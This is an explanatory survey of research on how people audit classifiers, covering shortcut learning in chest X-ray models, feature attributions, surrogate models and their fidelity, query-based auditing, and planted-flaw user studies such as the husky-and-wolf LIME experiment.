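# How people judge a classifier's logic: studies of explanation and auditing tools with their users

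## Judging a classifier's logic: the decision, the people and the tools

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify a chest X-ray as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or a card payment as "fraud" or "legitimate". Most classifiers in current use are machine-learning models, whose rules nobody writes by hand. Developers collect past cases with their correct answers, called labels, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The trained model can consist of millions of numbers, which no one can read like a checklist. Researchers have therefore built tools that explain a model's outputs or help people search it for faults. A much smaller number of studies, many of them from 2016 to 2023, test whether people who use these tools judge models any better.

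Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and reports high accuracy. Before any patient's care depends on the classifier, someone at the hospital has to decide whether its logic is acceptable. A classifier's logic is the set of features and rules it actually uses to reach its outputs, as distinct from how often those outputs are right.

The vendor's figure comes from a held-out test set, which is made up of cases that developers keep out of training so they can test the model on new material. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, put 70% of the patients from two American hospital systems into a training set, 10% into a tuning set for choosing the model's settings, and 20% into a test set. A high score on the test set shows that the model has done more than memorise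 its training cases. But the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so any quirk of those hospitals was present in both sets.

At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so knowing the hospital helped predict the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues scored their models by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pneumonia image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without pneumonia (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The neural network they trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both. One of the cues it picked up was a metal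 token that technicians place on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image.

This suggests, but does not show, that the pneumonia network used the hospital's identity. To test this, the team drew new training groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network scored 0.739 on their patients and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When almost all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals' patients and 0.641 on those in Indiana.

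A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A model that relies on one has learned a shortcut. Testing the model at another hospital will expose some shortcuts and miss others. Zech and colleagues point out that X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A model that detects the tube might score well at every hospital and still miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who doesn't have a tube yet. This remains a concern with newer models. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*, from August 2026, lists high accuracy that hides reliance on the wrong cues as a major concern in medical imaging.

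### What an auditing interface can show

An auditing interface is software that shows a model's behaviour so that a person can check it for faults. The hospital's reviewer might find up to four things in the interface.

The simplest is global accuracy, the share of all test cases that the classifier gets right, given as one number. (X-ray studies often report AUC in its place, with the same limitation: it is one figure for the whole test set.)

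An instance-level explanation describes why the model gave its output for one case. The most common type is feature attribution, which scores how much each input feature or image region contributed to that output. On an X-ray, the scores usually appear as a heat map laid over the image, also called a saliency map.

A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a small decision tree or a list of rules, that people fit to imitate a classifier's outputs and read in its place. *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) presents an interface built around a surrogate. The program generates artificial cases that resemble the training data, has the classifier label them, and fits an ordered list of IF-THEN rules to those labels. It displays the rules as a grid, with a row for each rule and a column for each feature. A surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases on which it gives the same output as the classifier.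 Fidelity is weaker evidence about the classifier's logic than it may seem, because two models can reach the same outputs in different ways.

The interface may also break results down by subgroup, or "slice", which is a set of cases that share a description, such as patients over 80. The pneumonia network shows why a reviewer would want this breakdown. Its AUC was 0.931 on the pooled test set but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone, because much of the pooled score came from telling the hospitals apart.

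Ming and colleagues designed their tool for doctors, analysts and other experts who know little about machine learning. They say these users need to know what the model has learned, how certain it is of each piece of that knowledge, which pieces it used for a given prediction, and when and where it is likely to fail. A heat map helps with the third of these but not much with the others. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) make a similar distinction in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They suggest that knowing the reasons for one decision may matter most to someone who must justify it, while detecting bias may require knowing the patterns in the model as a whole. The hospital's reviewer needs to know these overall patterns, but most explanation tools serve people who must justify a single decision. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) report in *Survey for Categorising Explainable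 AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that almost all studies in the field include some explanation of single cases.

### Three judgements that studies mix

A radiologist using such an interface could be judging whether an output is right, whether an explanation is convincing, or whether the model's logic is acceptable for use. Researchers often measure one of these judgments and draw conclusions about another.

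Whether an output is right depends on the patient, so a radiologist can often judge it from the X-ray without knowing anything about the model. Many studies of "appropriate reliance" examine this judgement by testing whether people accept a model's advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 such experiments and distinguishes appropriate reliance from trust, which is an attitude towards the system and can be high in someone who never checks its advice. Someone may also catch many wrong outputs without working out what they have in common.

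Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to its reader, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects what the model uses. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary text classifier whose explanation tool highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the tool because they learn that highlighted punctuation signals an error, yet none of the highlights reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither people's ratings nor their performance can establish faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't already know how the model works, so they have nothing to check it against.

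Experts can make a particular version of this mistake when they judge an explanation by its alignment with domain knowledge, which is the degree to which it points to features an expert would expect. Alignment does not measure faithfulness. A heat map centred on the lungs will look right to a radiologist whether or not the model used the lungs. A heat map that highlights the corner token will look wrong to her, but if it is faithful, it is the more valuable of the two. There is also no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, reports that researchers still assess it through proxy tests that rest on different assumptions, and that the results can vary across tasks and models.

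The hospital must decide whether a classifier's logic is acceptable for use, and accuracy does not settle that question. Ming and colleagues describe a health-care project in which a neural network clearly outscored a logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. The project used the simpler model because the domain experts could not see how the network worked and thought it too risky for real patients. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites a case in which the fault was visible. Models for predicting death from pneumonia gave unreasonably low risk scores to patients with asthma. Those patients did tend to survive in the records, but this was because hospitals routinely gave them more intensive care, which the models had no information about. The pattern was real, but using it to decide who could safely go home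 would have been dangerous.

Finding the asthma problem required knowing how hospitals treat asthma. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that judging whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise. Statistics can show that a feature and a label are correlated, but not whether a classifier should rely on that correlation.

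Experts in medicine can't tell whether the model uses the feature without a test on the model. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks similar to several published COVID-19 detectors, using positive and negative X-rays from different sources. Heat maps often highlighted the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the sources. To test whether the networks used these markers, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Experimenters can use the same kind of test to check a planted flaw, a fault they put into a model on purpose so that they know the right answer when they test whether people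 find it. Adebayo and colleagues, for instance, counted a model as relying on a hospital tag only if adding the tag to images changed its output to the expected class more than 85% of the time.

People do not always combine the two kinds of knowledge in time. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency-department X-rays from its inpatient ones without error. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and the hospital's archive stored one set with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they checked images by hand.

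### Domain users and other participants

A domain user, such as a doctor, fraud analyst or network operator, is an expert in the classifier's subject but need not know machine learning. An ML practitioner builds, tests or maintains machine-learning models. A practitioner can run a marker-swapping test but may not know which markers matter, while a domain user often knows which markers matter but can't run the test. Job titles are only a rough guide to what people know, and *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) proposes describing people by their knowledge and goals instead. Goals also differ within an organisation. Amarasinghe and colleagues distinguish developers looking for errors before release, leaders deciding whether to deploy a model, and front-line staff deciding whether to follow it in a particular case.

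Many studies recruit students or crowd workers instead of domain users or practitioners. Crowd workers do short paid tasks online through services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of the 22 reliance experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices. A review of saliency-map experiments, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), found lay participants in at least 61.8% of studies, domain experts in 8.8% and AI experts in 5.9%.

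The share of studies that use domain experts varies between reviews. Of the 121 studies covered in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), 57 reported what participants knew about the subject, and 35 of those used domain experts. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024) reports that 46.7% of the publications it surveyed involved domain experts in the analysis stage, and that a main use of general participants was to evaluate tasks that people and AI carry out together. In medicine, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) kept 82 user studies for *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and excluded 18 papers because the participants had no relevant knowledge, such as people without medical training who evaluated a breast-cancer predictor.

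These findings come only from papers that tested their methods with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could identify only 128, or 0.7%, that did so. They searched for phrases in titles and abstracts, so they probably missed some, but they note that even ten times as many would be only 7%. Many of the 128 recruited college students, and several had only two or three domain experts.

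Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend lay participants for general questions, such as which form of explanation people grasp best under time pressure, because they are cheaper and easier to recruit in large numbers. But crowd workers don't know that a portable scanner or a history of asthma should raise suspicion. Radiologists may therefore notice more than a null result from crowd workers suggests, and positive results on familiar photographs may overstate what anyone would notice on an X-ray.

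### Kinds of study

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. Experts may do the real task or a simplified part of it, lay people may do a simplified task, or researchers may compute a stand-in for quality with no participants. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) combines two of these levels. In one study, doctors and trainees in dermatology diagnosed skin disease; in the other, 104 lay people, mostly university staff or students, did a simulated task. Amarasinghe and colleagues argue, however, that success on a stand-in task, such as guessing the model's output, does not predict whether an explanation helps with the real one.

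Method matters as much as realism, since an experiment and an interview with the same radiologists would answer different questions.

| Kind of study | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Work out or compute the properties of a model, a measure or an explanation method, without participants | Whether a tool could reveal a given fault at all | Whether a person would notice |
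| Controlled experiment | Give comparable groups different displays, often with a planted flaw, and compare their answers | Whether a display changes what people detect or decide | Whether the effect holds for other people, tasks and models |
| Observed session | Watch people, usually few, work through a tool and talk about what they are doing | How people search, where they get stuck, what they misread | How common the behaviour is, and whether they would do better without the tool |
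| Interview or survey | Ask people about their work and what they need | What users believe they lack before they can decide | Whether getting it would improve their judgement |
| Completed audit | Examine an actual model for faults and report them, as DeGrave and colleagues did | That particular people with particular methods could find a particular fault | Which faults they missed, and whether a hospital's own staff could do the same |

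## What accuracy, single-case explanations and surrogates can establish

People can only notice a flaw if the information they have could reveal it. Arithmetic largely determines how much an accuracy figure, a set of heat maps or a surrogate could reveal. The hospitals, payments and loans in the examples below are invented.

### What 90% accuracy leaves open

In an invented test set of 1,000 chest X-rays from one hospital, 500 show disease. Technicians there often place a small tag on the X-rays of seriously ill patients, so the tag appears on 450 of the diseased X-rays and 50 of the healthy ones. A classifier that ignores the lungs and outputs "disease" only when it detects the tag gets 450 diseased and 450 healthy cases right, which is 90% accuracy. At a hospital without tags, the same classifier outputs "no disease" for everyone.

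Its accuracy at the second hospital might not fall. If only 50 of 1,000 patients there have the disease, the classifier is right about the other 950 and its accuracy is 95%. To see the failure, the reviewer would have to look at the share of diseased patients it finds, which drops from 90% to zero.

A bigger test set from the first hospital would tell the reviewer more precisely how often the classifier is right there, but not why. With 1,000 cases, a score of 90% has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way, and 100,000 cases would cut that to about 0.2 points.

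A second classifier that does examine the lungs could also score 90%. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, discuss this as the "Rashomon effect", in which several models often perform almost equally well while relying on different features, so accuracy alone cannot justify choosing one of them. In the invented example, the difference would appear on the 100 X-rays whose tag doesn't match the diagnosis, all of which the tag classifier gets wrong. Breaking the results down by tag would expose this, but someone first has to think of the tag or find it with a subgroup tool.

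### How many explanations a reviewer would have to read

A faithful heat map would quickly expose the tag classifier. Half the X-rays carry the tag, so a reviewer who opens five at random has a 97% chance of seeing at least one tagged image.

Rare flaws are much harder to find this way. Suppose a flaw shows in 2% of cases (again an invented figure) and the reviewer reads explanations of randomly chosen cases. The chance that at least one of 20 explanations shows the flaw is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read 149 explanations.

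This assumes that the explanations are faithful and that the reviewer recognises the flaw every time it appears. If she recognises it half the time, 20 explanations give her an 18% chance of noticing it, and she needs 299 to reach 95%. Reading only the cases that the classifier got wrong can leave out many that show the flaw, because a shortcut often produces right answers. The tag classifier classified 450 of the 500 tagged X-rays correctly.

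One suspicious case is also weak evidence of how common the flaw is. Someone who checks 20 heat maps is about as likely to find exactly one odd map when the flaw affects 1% of cases as when it affects 15%.

### From single cases to a general claim

People usually read explanations of single cases to learn something about the classifier in general. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, developed a way to test such generalisations. Their main example is the language model RoBERTa, used to classify the sentiment of sentences as positive or negative. They explained its outputs with SHAP, a widely used feature-attribution method that divides a model's output for one case among the input features. In one sentence, "memorable" scored 0.48 and "for" scored −0.02. A reader might conclude that the model gives strongly positive words a lot of weight and ignores common function words such as "for"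 and "the" ("stop words").

An ExSum rule states this kind of conclusion precisely enough to check. One part of the rule picks out a set of words, and the other gives the range in which their scores should fall. The reader's first conclusion becomes: words more positive than "memorable" have scores between 0.48 and 1. Zhou and colleagues then compute three measures:

- Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies, here 1.6%.
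- Validity is the share of those words whose scores do fall in the range, here 3.1%.
- Sharpness is high when the range is narrow. It is one minus the chance that a randomly chosen word's score would fall in the range, here 99.8%.

So the rule is precise but almost always wrong. Making it right 90% of the time requires widening the range to between −0.01 and 1, which cuts sharpness to 28.6%. The wider rule amounts to little more than the claim that positive words seldom count against a positive output. The conclusion about stop words holds more often, but only 64% of them have scores between −0.05 and 0.05.

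Reading more explanations had limited benefit in a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, in which a reader generalised from 1, 10 or 30 sentences in one of three ways. A reader who started from beliefs about how the model should work generally reached conclusions with low validity. A reader who took the typical range of the scores seen so far did better, but with 10 sentences only one combination of rule and sampling method passed 80% validity. A reader who kept a separate rule for every word had more than 500 rules after 30 sentences, and similar words had very different ranges. These strategies were computed, and real readers may be more or less cautious.

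The team then wrote rules carefully, using 300 sentences and software that tuned the ranges. This took about three hours and produced nine rules that covered every word. On 1,910 other sentences the rules were valid 89.4% of the time, but the ranges were so wide that a random score would have fallen inside them about three-quarters of the time. Unexpectedly, the team also found that stop words sometimes had more influence than strong sentiment words, and traced part of this to a bias against the ungrammatical sentences that SHAP creates when it removes words. A second model, which judged whether two questions meant the same thing, needed eleven rules and gave similarly loose results.

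ExSum tests whether a conclusion fits the explanation scores, not whether the scores are faithful, so a rule with 90% validity could still be a good summary of misleading scores.

### What an average can hide

Most explanation software offers a quicker way to get from single cases to the whole model, which is to average the absolute value of each feature's attribution across all cases and rank the features by the result. This average can hide a rare flaw. Suppose one feature has an attribution of 1 in 2% of cases and 0 in the rest, while another has an attribution of 0.1 in every case. The averages are 0.02 and 0.1, so the first feature ranks well below the second, even though its attribution is ten times as large in those 2% of cases.

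*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of ranking features in a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000. Capital loss ranked eighth by average attribution but second by range, the gap between its highest and lowest attributions, because a few people had unusually large losses. Capital gain ranked third by average, although it was among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower average (0.43, compared with 0.73 for capital gain) but were in the top three for 34% of people.

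In the summer of 2020, Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten ML developers who all used averaged feature rankings in their work. Seven returned to examine a model, first with the usual ranking and then with three more, which ranked features by range, by range without outliers, and by how often they were in the top three. Five of the seven used disagreements between the rankings to look for problems or new insights. One noticed a group of patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is probably a data error. Participants also became less certain about what the model had learned, which the researchers had hoped for because the first ranking had encouraged simple answers. The researchers did not score anyone's conclusions against a known fault. Participants most often objected to the time it would take to compare four rankings.

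*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves that a feature can have a SHAP value of exactly zero in every real case even though the model's output depends on it. Adding more statistics to the SHAP average would not reveal this dependence. The usual version of SHAP estimates what the model would do without a feature by filling in values drawn from other cases. This creates combinations that never occur, such as a two-year-old who has smoked for 40 years. In the SHAP calculation, the model's outputs for these impossible cases can cancel out the feature's effect on real ones.

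Bhattacharjee and colleagues built their counterexample by mathematical optimisation, so it doesn't show how often such cases arise by accident. But someone could create one on purpose, and they note that earlier researchers exploited the same weakness to make an unfair algorithm look fair. Their remedy, which is easy to apply, is to shuffle each column of the data table separately and then compute the SHAP values on the shuffled table. They prove that a small average SHAP value then justifies dropping the feature.

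### How developers fit and score a surrogate

A surrogate describes the whole classifier from the start. For a small decision tree, an example that Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) use in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, the steps are:

1. Collect a set of cases, real or artificial.
2. Run the classifier, f, on each case and record its output. The correct answers play no part.
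3. Train the tree, g, to predict the recorded outputs. The training procedure looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates the cases f called "disease" from the rest, then repeats this within each branch until the tree reaches a size limit.
4. Run f and g on new cases and count how often they match.

The result of the last step is the surrogate's fidelity. For n cases:

fidelity = (1/n) × (number of cases where g(x) = f(x))

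For the invented tag classifier, the rule "if there is a tag, output disease" has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. A surrogate with this one-line rule shows the reviewer the flaw. Experts have used Trustee, a surrogate tool for network classifiers, to find real shortcuts this way. But a surrogate can only include features from the data it was fitted to. If that data has columns for age, sex and clinical findings but not for the tag, the tag will never appear in the tree.

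A surrogate can also have high fidelity without capturing the classifier's logic. Suppose a fraud classifier outputs "legitimate" for 99% of payments. A surrogate that always outputs "legitimate" has 99% fidelity but contains no information about how the classifier picks out the other 1%. Likewise, if a classifier and an unrelated model are each right in 95% of cases in a two-class task, they must agree in at least 90% of cases, because they can disagree only when one of them is wrong.

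The cases where a surrogate and its classifier disagree may also cluster. A surrogate with 95% fidelity on 1,000 patients disagrees with the classifier on 50. If 45 of those are in a subgroup of 60, the surrogate matches the classifier for only 15 of the 60, so its fidelity there is 25%. For the other 940 patients it is 99.5%. A doctor reading the surrogate would have an excellent guide to the classifier for most patients but a bad one for that subgroup, and she couldn't tell this from the 95% figure.

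Gaps in fidelity between groups also occur in real data, though they are smaller than in this invented case. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested four explanation methods on datasets about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% lower than the average. Giving these groups more weight when fitting the surrogate reduced the gaps but did not remove them.

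Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that a surrogate can hide unfairness when its errors differ between groups. Suppose a lender's classifier approves 60% of one group and 40% of another. If the surrogate's approval rate is ten points too low for the first group and ten points too high for the second, it approves 50% of each and shows no disparity. Anyone who uses a surrogate to check for discrimination therefore needs to know its fidelity for each group. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends flagging the regions where a surrogate of the whole model is unreliable, and Yuan and colleagues measure fidelity separately for each rule.

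### Two surrogates, opposite conclusions

A surrogate can have high fidelity in every subgroup that someone thinks to check and still not establish what logic the classifier uses, because features tend to occur together. In another invented set of 1,000 X-rays, 480 have both a shadow on the lung and a tag, 480 have neither, and 40 have only one of the two. A developer fits two surrogates, one that outputs "disease" if there is a shadow and another that does so if there is a tag.

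| X-rays | Number | Classifier outputs "disease" | Matches with shadow rule | Matches with tag rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow and tag | 480 | 480 | 480 | 480 |
| Neither | 480 | 0 | 480 | 480 |
| Shadow only | 20 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Tag only | 20 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 501 | 983 | 977 |

The shadow rule has 98.3% fidelity and the tag rule 97.7%. A radiologist shown the first would probably approve the classifier, and one shown the second would reject it. The two rules give the same output for 960 of the 1,000 X-rays, so their fidelity can differ by at most 4 percentage points. Only the other 40 X-rays can provide evidence for one rule over the other. They include 20 patients with a shadow and no tag, and the classifier gives "disease" for only 12 of them. If that rate held at a hospital without tags, the classifier would miss 40% of patients with a shadow, although the shadow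 rule predicts that it would miss none.

Researchers can get more evidence by making more cases like those 40, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped markers between X-rays. Without such a test, a reader is likely to prefer the rule that aligns with domain knowledge. (Whether people trust misleading surrogates is a question for experiments.)

Chance can also decide which rule the reader sees, because the two rules differ by six matches in 1,000 and another sample could reverse their order. *Approximation Trees* (2018) describes this as a general weakness of tree surrogates, since a small change in the data can put a different feature near the top of the tree and change everything beneath it. It proposes generating enough artificial cases that a new batch would very probably produce the same tree. *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation* (2016) measures the problem by building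 several trees from the same model and comparing their structure. A reviewer could ask a vendor for the same check. If the top question changes from one tree to the next, she shouldn't rely on any of them. A stable tree is better, but it may be stable only because the procedure selects the same stand-in feature each time.

The few outputs that a surrogate misses may be the ones that justified using a complex classifier. Suppose a neural network is 94% accurate and a simple model trained on the same data is 90% accurate. A surrogate with 95% fidelity to the network could be as low as 89% accurate, which would erase the network's advantage over the simple model. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found real examples in networks that predict quantities instead of classes. Several surrogates that closely matched their network predicted less accurately than a simple linear model trained directly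 on the data.

### Fidelity and size

Enlarging a surrogate can raise its fidelity, but each extra level of yes-or-no questions can double the number of endpoints in a tree, to as many as 16 with four levels and 1,024 with ten. Yuan and colleagues note that trees and rule sets often have to grow so large to match a complex model that they become unreadable. Their tool therefore lets users set the minimum fidelity of a rule, how many cases it must cover, how long it may be and how finely it divides each feature.

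*Context-Adaptive Inference* expresses the trade-off as a single quantity to minimise, which in simplified form is:

(mismatch with the classifier) + λ × (size of the surrogate)

The number λ sets how heavily the procedure penalizes a surrogate's size. A high λ favors a short surrogate that matches the classifier less often. No value is correct on technical grounds alone, since the choice depends on how much a reader can take in and how much error is acceptable in the decision.

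Recent work has applied surrogates to language models that classify text, which has no ready-made table of features. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) presents ProtoSurE, a surrogate that compares each sentence of a text with stored example sentences, or prototypes. In the paper's illustration, a sentence about a spotless hotel room has a similarity of 0.92 to a "cleanliness" prototype, which has a weight of 0.95 for the positive class. The sentence therefore adds 0.87 (0.92 × 0.95) to the positive score. The surrogate adds up these contributions for each class and outputs the class with the highest total.

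ProtoSurE matched the outputs of four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters 89.58% of the time on average across four datasets. Wei and colleagues call this accuracy, but it is fidelity in the sense used here. For one model's classification of hotel reviews, fidelity was 96.7% with 10 prototypes, 98.0% with 40 and 98.2% with 100, so the last 60 prototypes gave readers much more to inspect for almost no gain. Wei and colleagues suggest using 20 to 40. During training, ProtoSurE uses attributions from the language model to learn which words mattered. Leaving these out lowered average fidelity by less than one point, so the surrogate could match the outputs nearly as well without information about which words the model relied on. Wei and colleagues warn that the explanations may mislead if the surrogate doesn't fully match the model. They judged the prototypes easy to understand but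 did not test them with readers.

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes its features from a language model's intermediate states, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes a text. It translates these states into words from the model's vocabulary, treats each word as present or absent, and fits a short rule to the classifier's outputs. On six two-class tasks with a model of 0.8 billion parameters, rules with one variable had an average fidelity of 76.7%, and rules with 16 had 88.8%. Fidelity depended heavily on the task. Rules with 16 variables reached 98.3% for spam messages but 75.0% for sarcasm.

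The rules were less faithful on the classifier's errors, which matters for auditing. They matched its output on only 66.2% of the 281 test cases it got wrong. Gao and colleagues then kept the same variables but refitted the rules to the correct answers instead of the classifier's outputs. Overall fidelity was almost unchanged at 88.7%, and the rules still matched 63.7% of the errors. Fidelity therefore barely differed between rules fitted to imitate this classifier and rules fitted to the correct answers. An auditor who wants to know why a classifier fails should ask for fidelity on its errors.

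The variables are also easy to misread. A variable named "amazing" stands for a pattern in the model's internal state, and that pattern often occurs in texts that don't contain the word. On average, a variable's name appeared in the input only 9.8% of the times the variable was present. J-Miner's best evidence about the model's logic comes from a different test. The team deleted the words linked to the most influential variable in a text and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted. On average, it did so 12.45 percentage points more often than after random deletions of the same number of words. This tests the classifier itself, although one deletion can change several variables at once.

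In a further experiment, the team trained a small separate model to predict the 16 variables from the text alone. The version with the highest fidelity, 93.3%, was worse at recovering the classifier's internal states than a version with 91.1% fidelity. The rules also apply only to the exact version of the classifier the team analysed, so a vendor who updates it would have to refit them.

### When explanations shorten an audit

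An auditor who suspects a particular feature can test it directly, and explanations can save her a great deal of work. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates how much work they save when a company keeps its model secret but answers queries. The auditor sends a case and receives the model's output and an explanation. She wants to know whether the model is sensitive to one feature, meaning that at least one pair of cases differs only in that feature and gets different outputs.

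Without explanations, she can test random pairs. If 2% of pairs get different outputs, she must test 149 to have a 95% chance of finding one. The number grows with (1/ε) × log(1/δ), where ε is the share of such pairs she wants to detect and δ is the risk of missing them.

With the right explanation and a simple enough model, one query can show whether a classifier uses a particular feature. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. A counterfactual explanation gives the most similar case that would get the other output. Suppose a lender's linear classifier has weights for income, debt and distance from the city centre. The smallest change that turns a rejection into an approval changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the distance stays the same only if its weight is zero. An auditor can therefore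 tell whether the classifier uses distance by checking whether it changed in the counterfactual.

Other explanations help less reliably. An "anchor" describes a region around a case in which the model's output stays the same. In the worst case, anchors give the auditor of a linear classifier no information beyond the output. But when Yadav and colleagues simulated typical anchors on census income data, the auditor needed less than half as many queries to estimate the model equally well.

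For decision trees, the explanation is the path of questions that led to the output. In the worst case, the number of queries an auditor needs grows with the number of nodes in the tree, but the averages in the experiment were much lower. For a tree with 188 nodes trained on the census data, the auditor needed 11 queries to find that the model used gender, compared with 248 for random testing. For a credit model with 1,030 nodes, the figures were 54 and 905. Every tree in the experiment did use the suspected feature, so these figures show how much faster explanations make it to confirm a suspicion. To show that a tree does not use a feature, the auditor would have to explore the whole tree.

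The results depend on strong assumptions. The auditor must know what type of model she is auditing, and the company must answer truthfully. The single-query result also requires the model to be linear. A neural network's boundary between classes can curve, so one counterfactual would describe only the area around one case. The auditor must also be able to change one feature at a time, which is easy in a loan application but harder in an X-ray.

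If the company answers every query from a different, cleaner model, the auditor cannot detect it. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model instead. If the outputs are genuine but the explanations may be false, the auditor can check the explanations, but this can take more samples than they save. By their bound, checking an anchor's stated precision to within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 4,600 samples, whereas testing the feature without explanations takes 149 random pairs. They conclude that if the company may well be lying, an auditor should ignore the anchors and test the model's outputs directly. In all of these procedures, the auditor also has to name the suspected feature before she starts.

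## Experiments with planted flaws: do users find spurious correlations?

A reviewer can look straight at an explanation that reveals a flaw and miss it, or notice it and approve the model anyway. To measure how often this happens, researchers plant a flaw themselves. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a false cue and add it to the training images of one class, for example by pasting a hospital tag onto every X-ray of a young child.
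2. Train a model on these images and check that it relies on the cue.
3. Show participants the model's outputs, with explanations for some people and without them for others.
4. Ask whether they would deploy the model, and why.

Since the researchers know that the model is flawed, they can count how many participants wrongly approve it. That count means little without two comparisons. Participants should also judge a sound model, because someone who rejects every model will catch every flaw. One group should see no explanations, because people sometimes find the spurious cue from the model's outputs alone. If 70% of people reject a flawed model after seeing heat maps, we can credit the maps only if fewer people reject it without them and most people still accept the sound model. Several of the studies below lack one of these comparisons.

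### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, ran an early experiment of this kind to test LIME, their method for explaining single outputs. LIME divides a photo into patches of similar pixels, greys out random sets of patches and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting altered photos more if they are closer to the original. This sum serves as a surrogate for the model on that one photo, and LIME displays the patches with the largest weights.

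The team trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using only 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photos with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three judges read the answers and decided by majority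 whether each student had named the snow or background.

After the 27 students saw the explanations, the number who named the snow rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

The rise from 12 to 25 is large, but the experiment had no control group. Some students might have found the snow just by looking at the photos again, or because being asked the same question twice hinted that their first answer had missed something. The experiment also had no sound classifier for comparison, so part of the fall in trust could come from a general tendency to doubt any model after seeing how it works. The two errors made the snow easier to spot for the 12 students who named it at the start, and a reviewer with thousands of photos would seldom come across such a pair.

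Ribeiro and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare two classifiers that sorted documents into "Christianity" and "atheism". One was trained on an old collection of newsgroup messages, including their headers and the names of frequent posters. The word "Posting", for example, appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The other was trained on the same messages after the researchers had removed many of these words. The first classifier was more accurate on held-out messages (94.0% compared with 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% compared with 69.0%).

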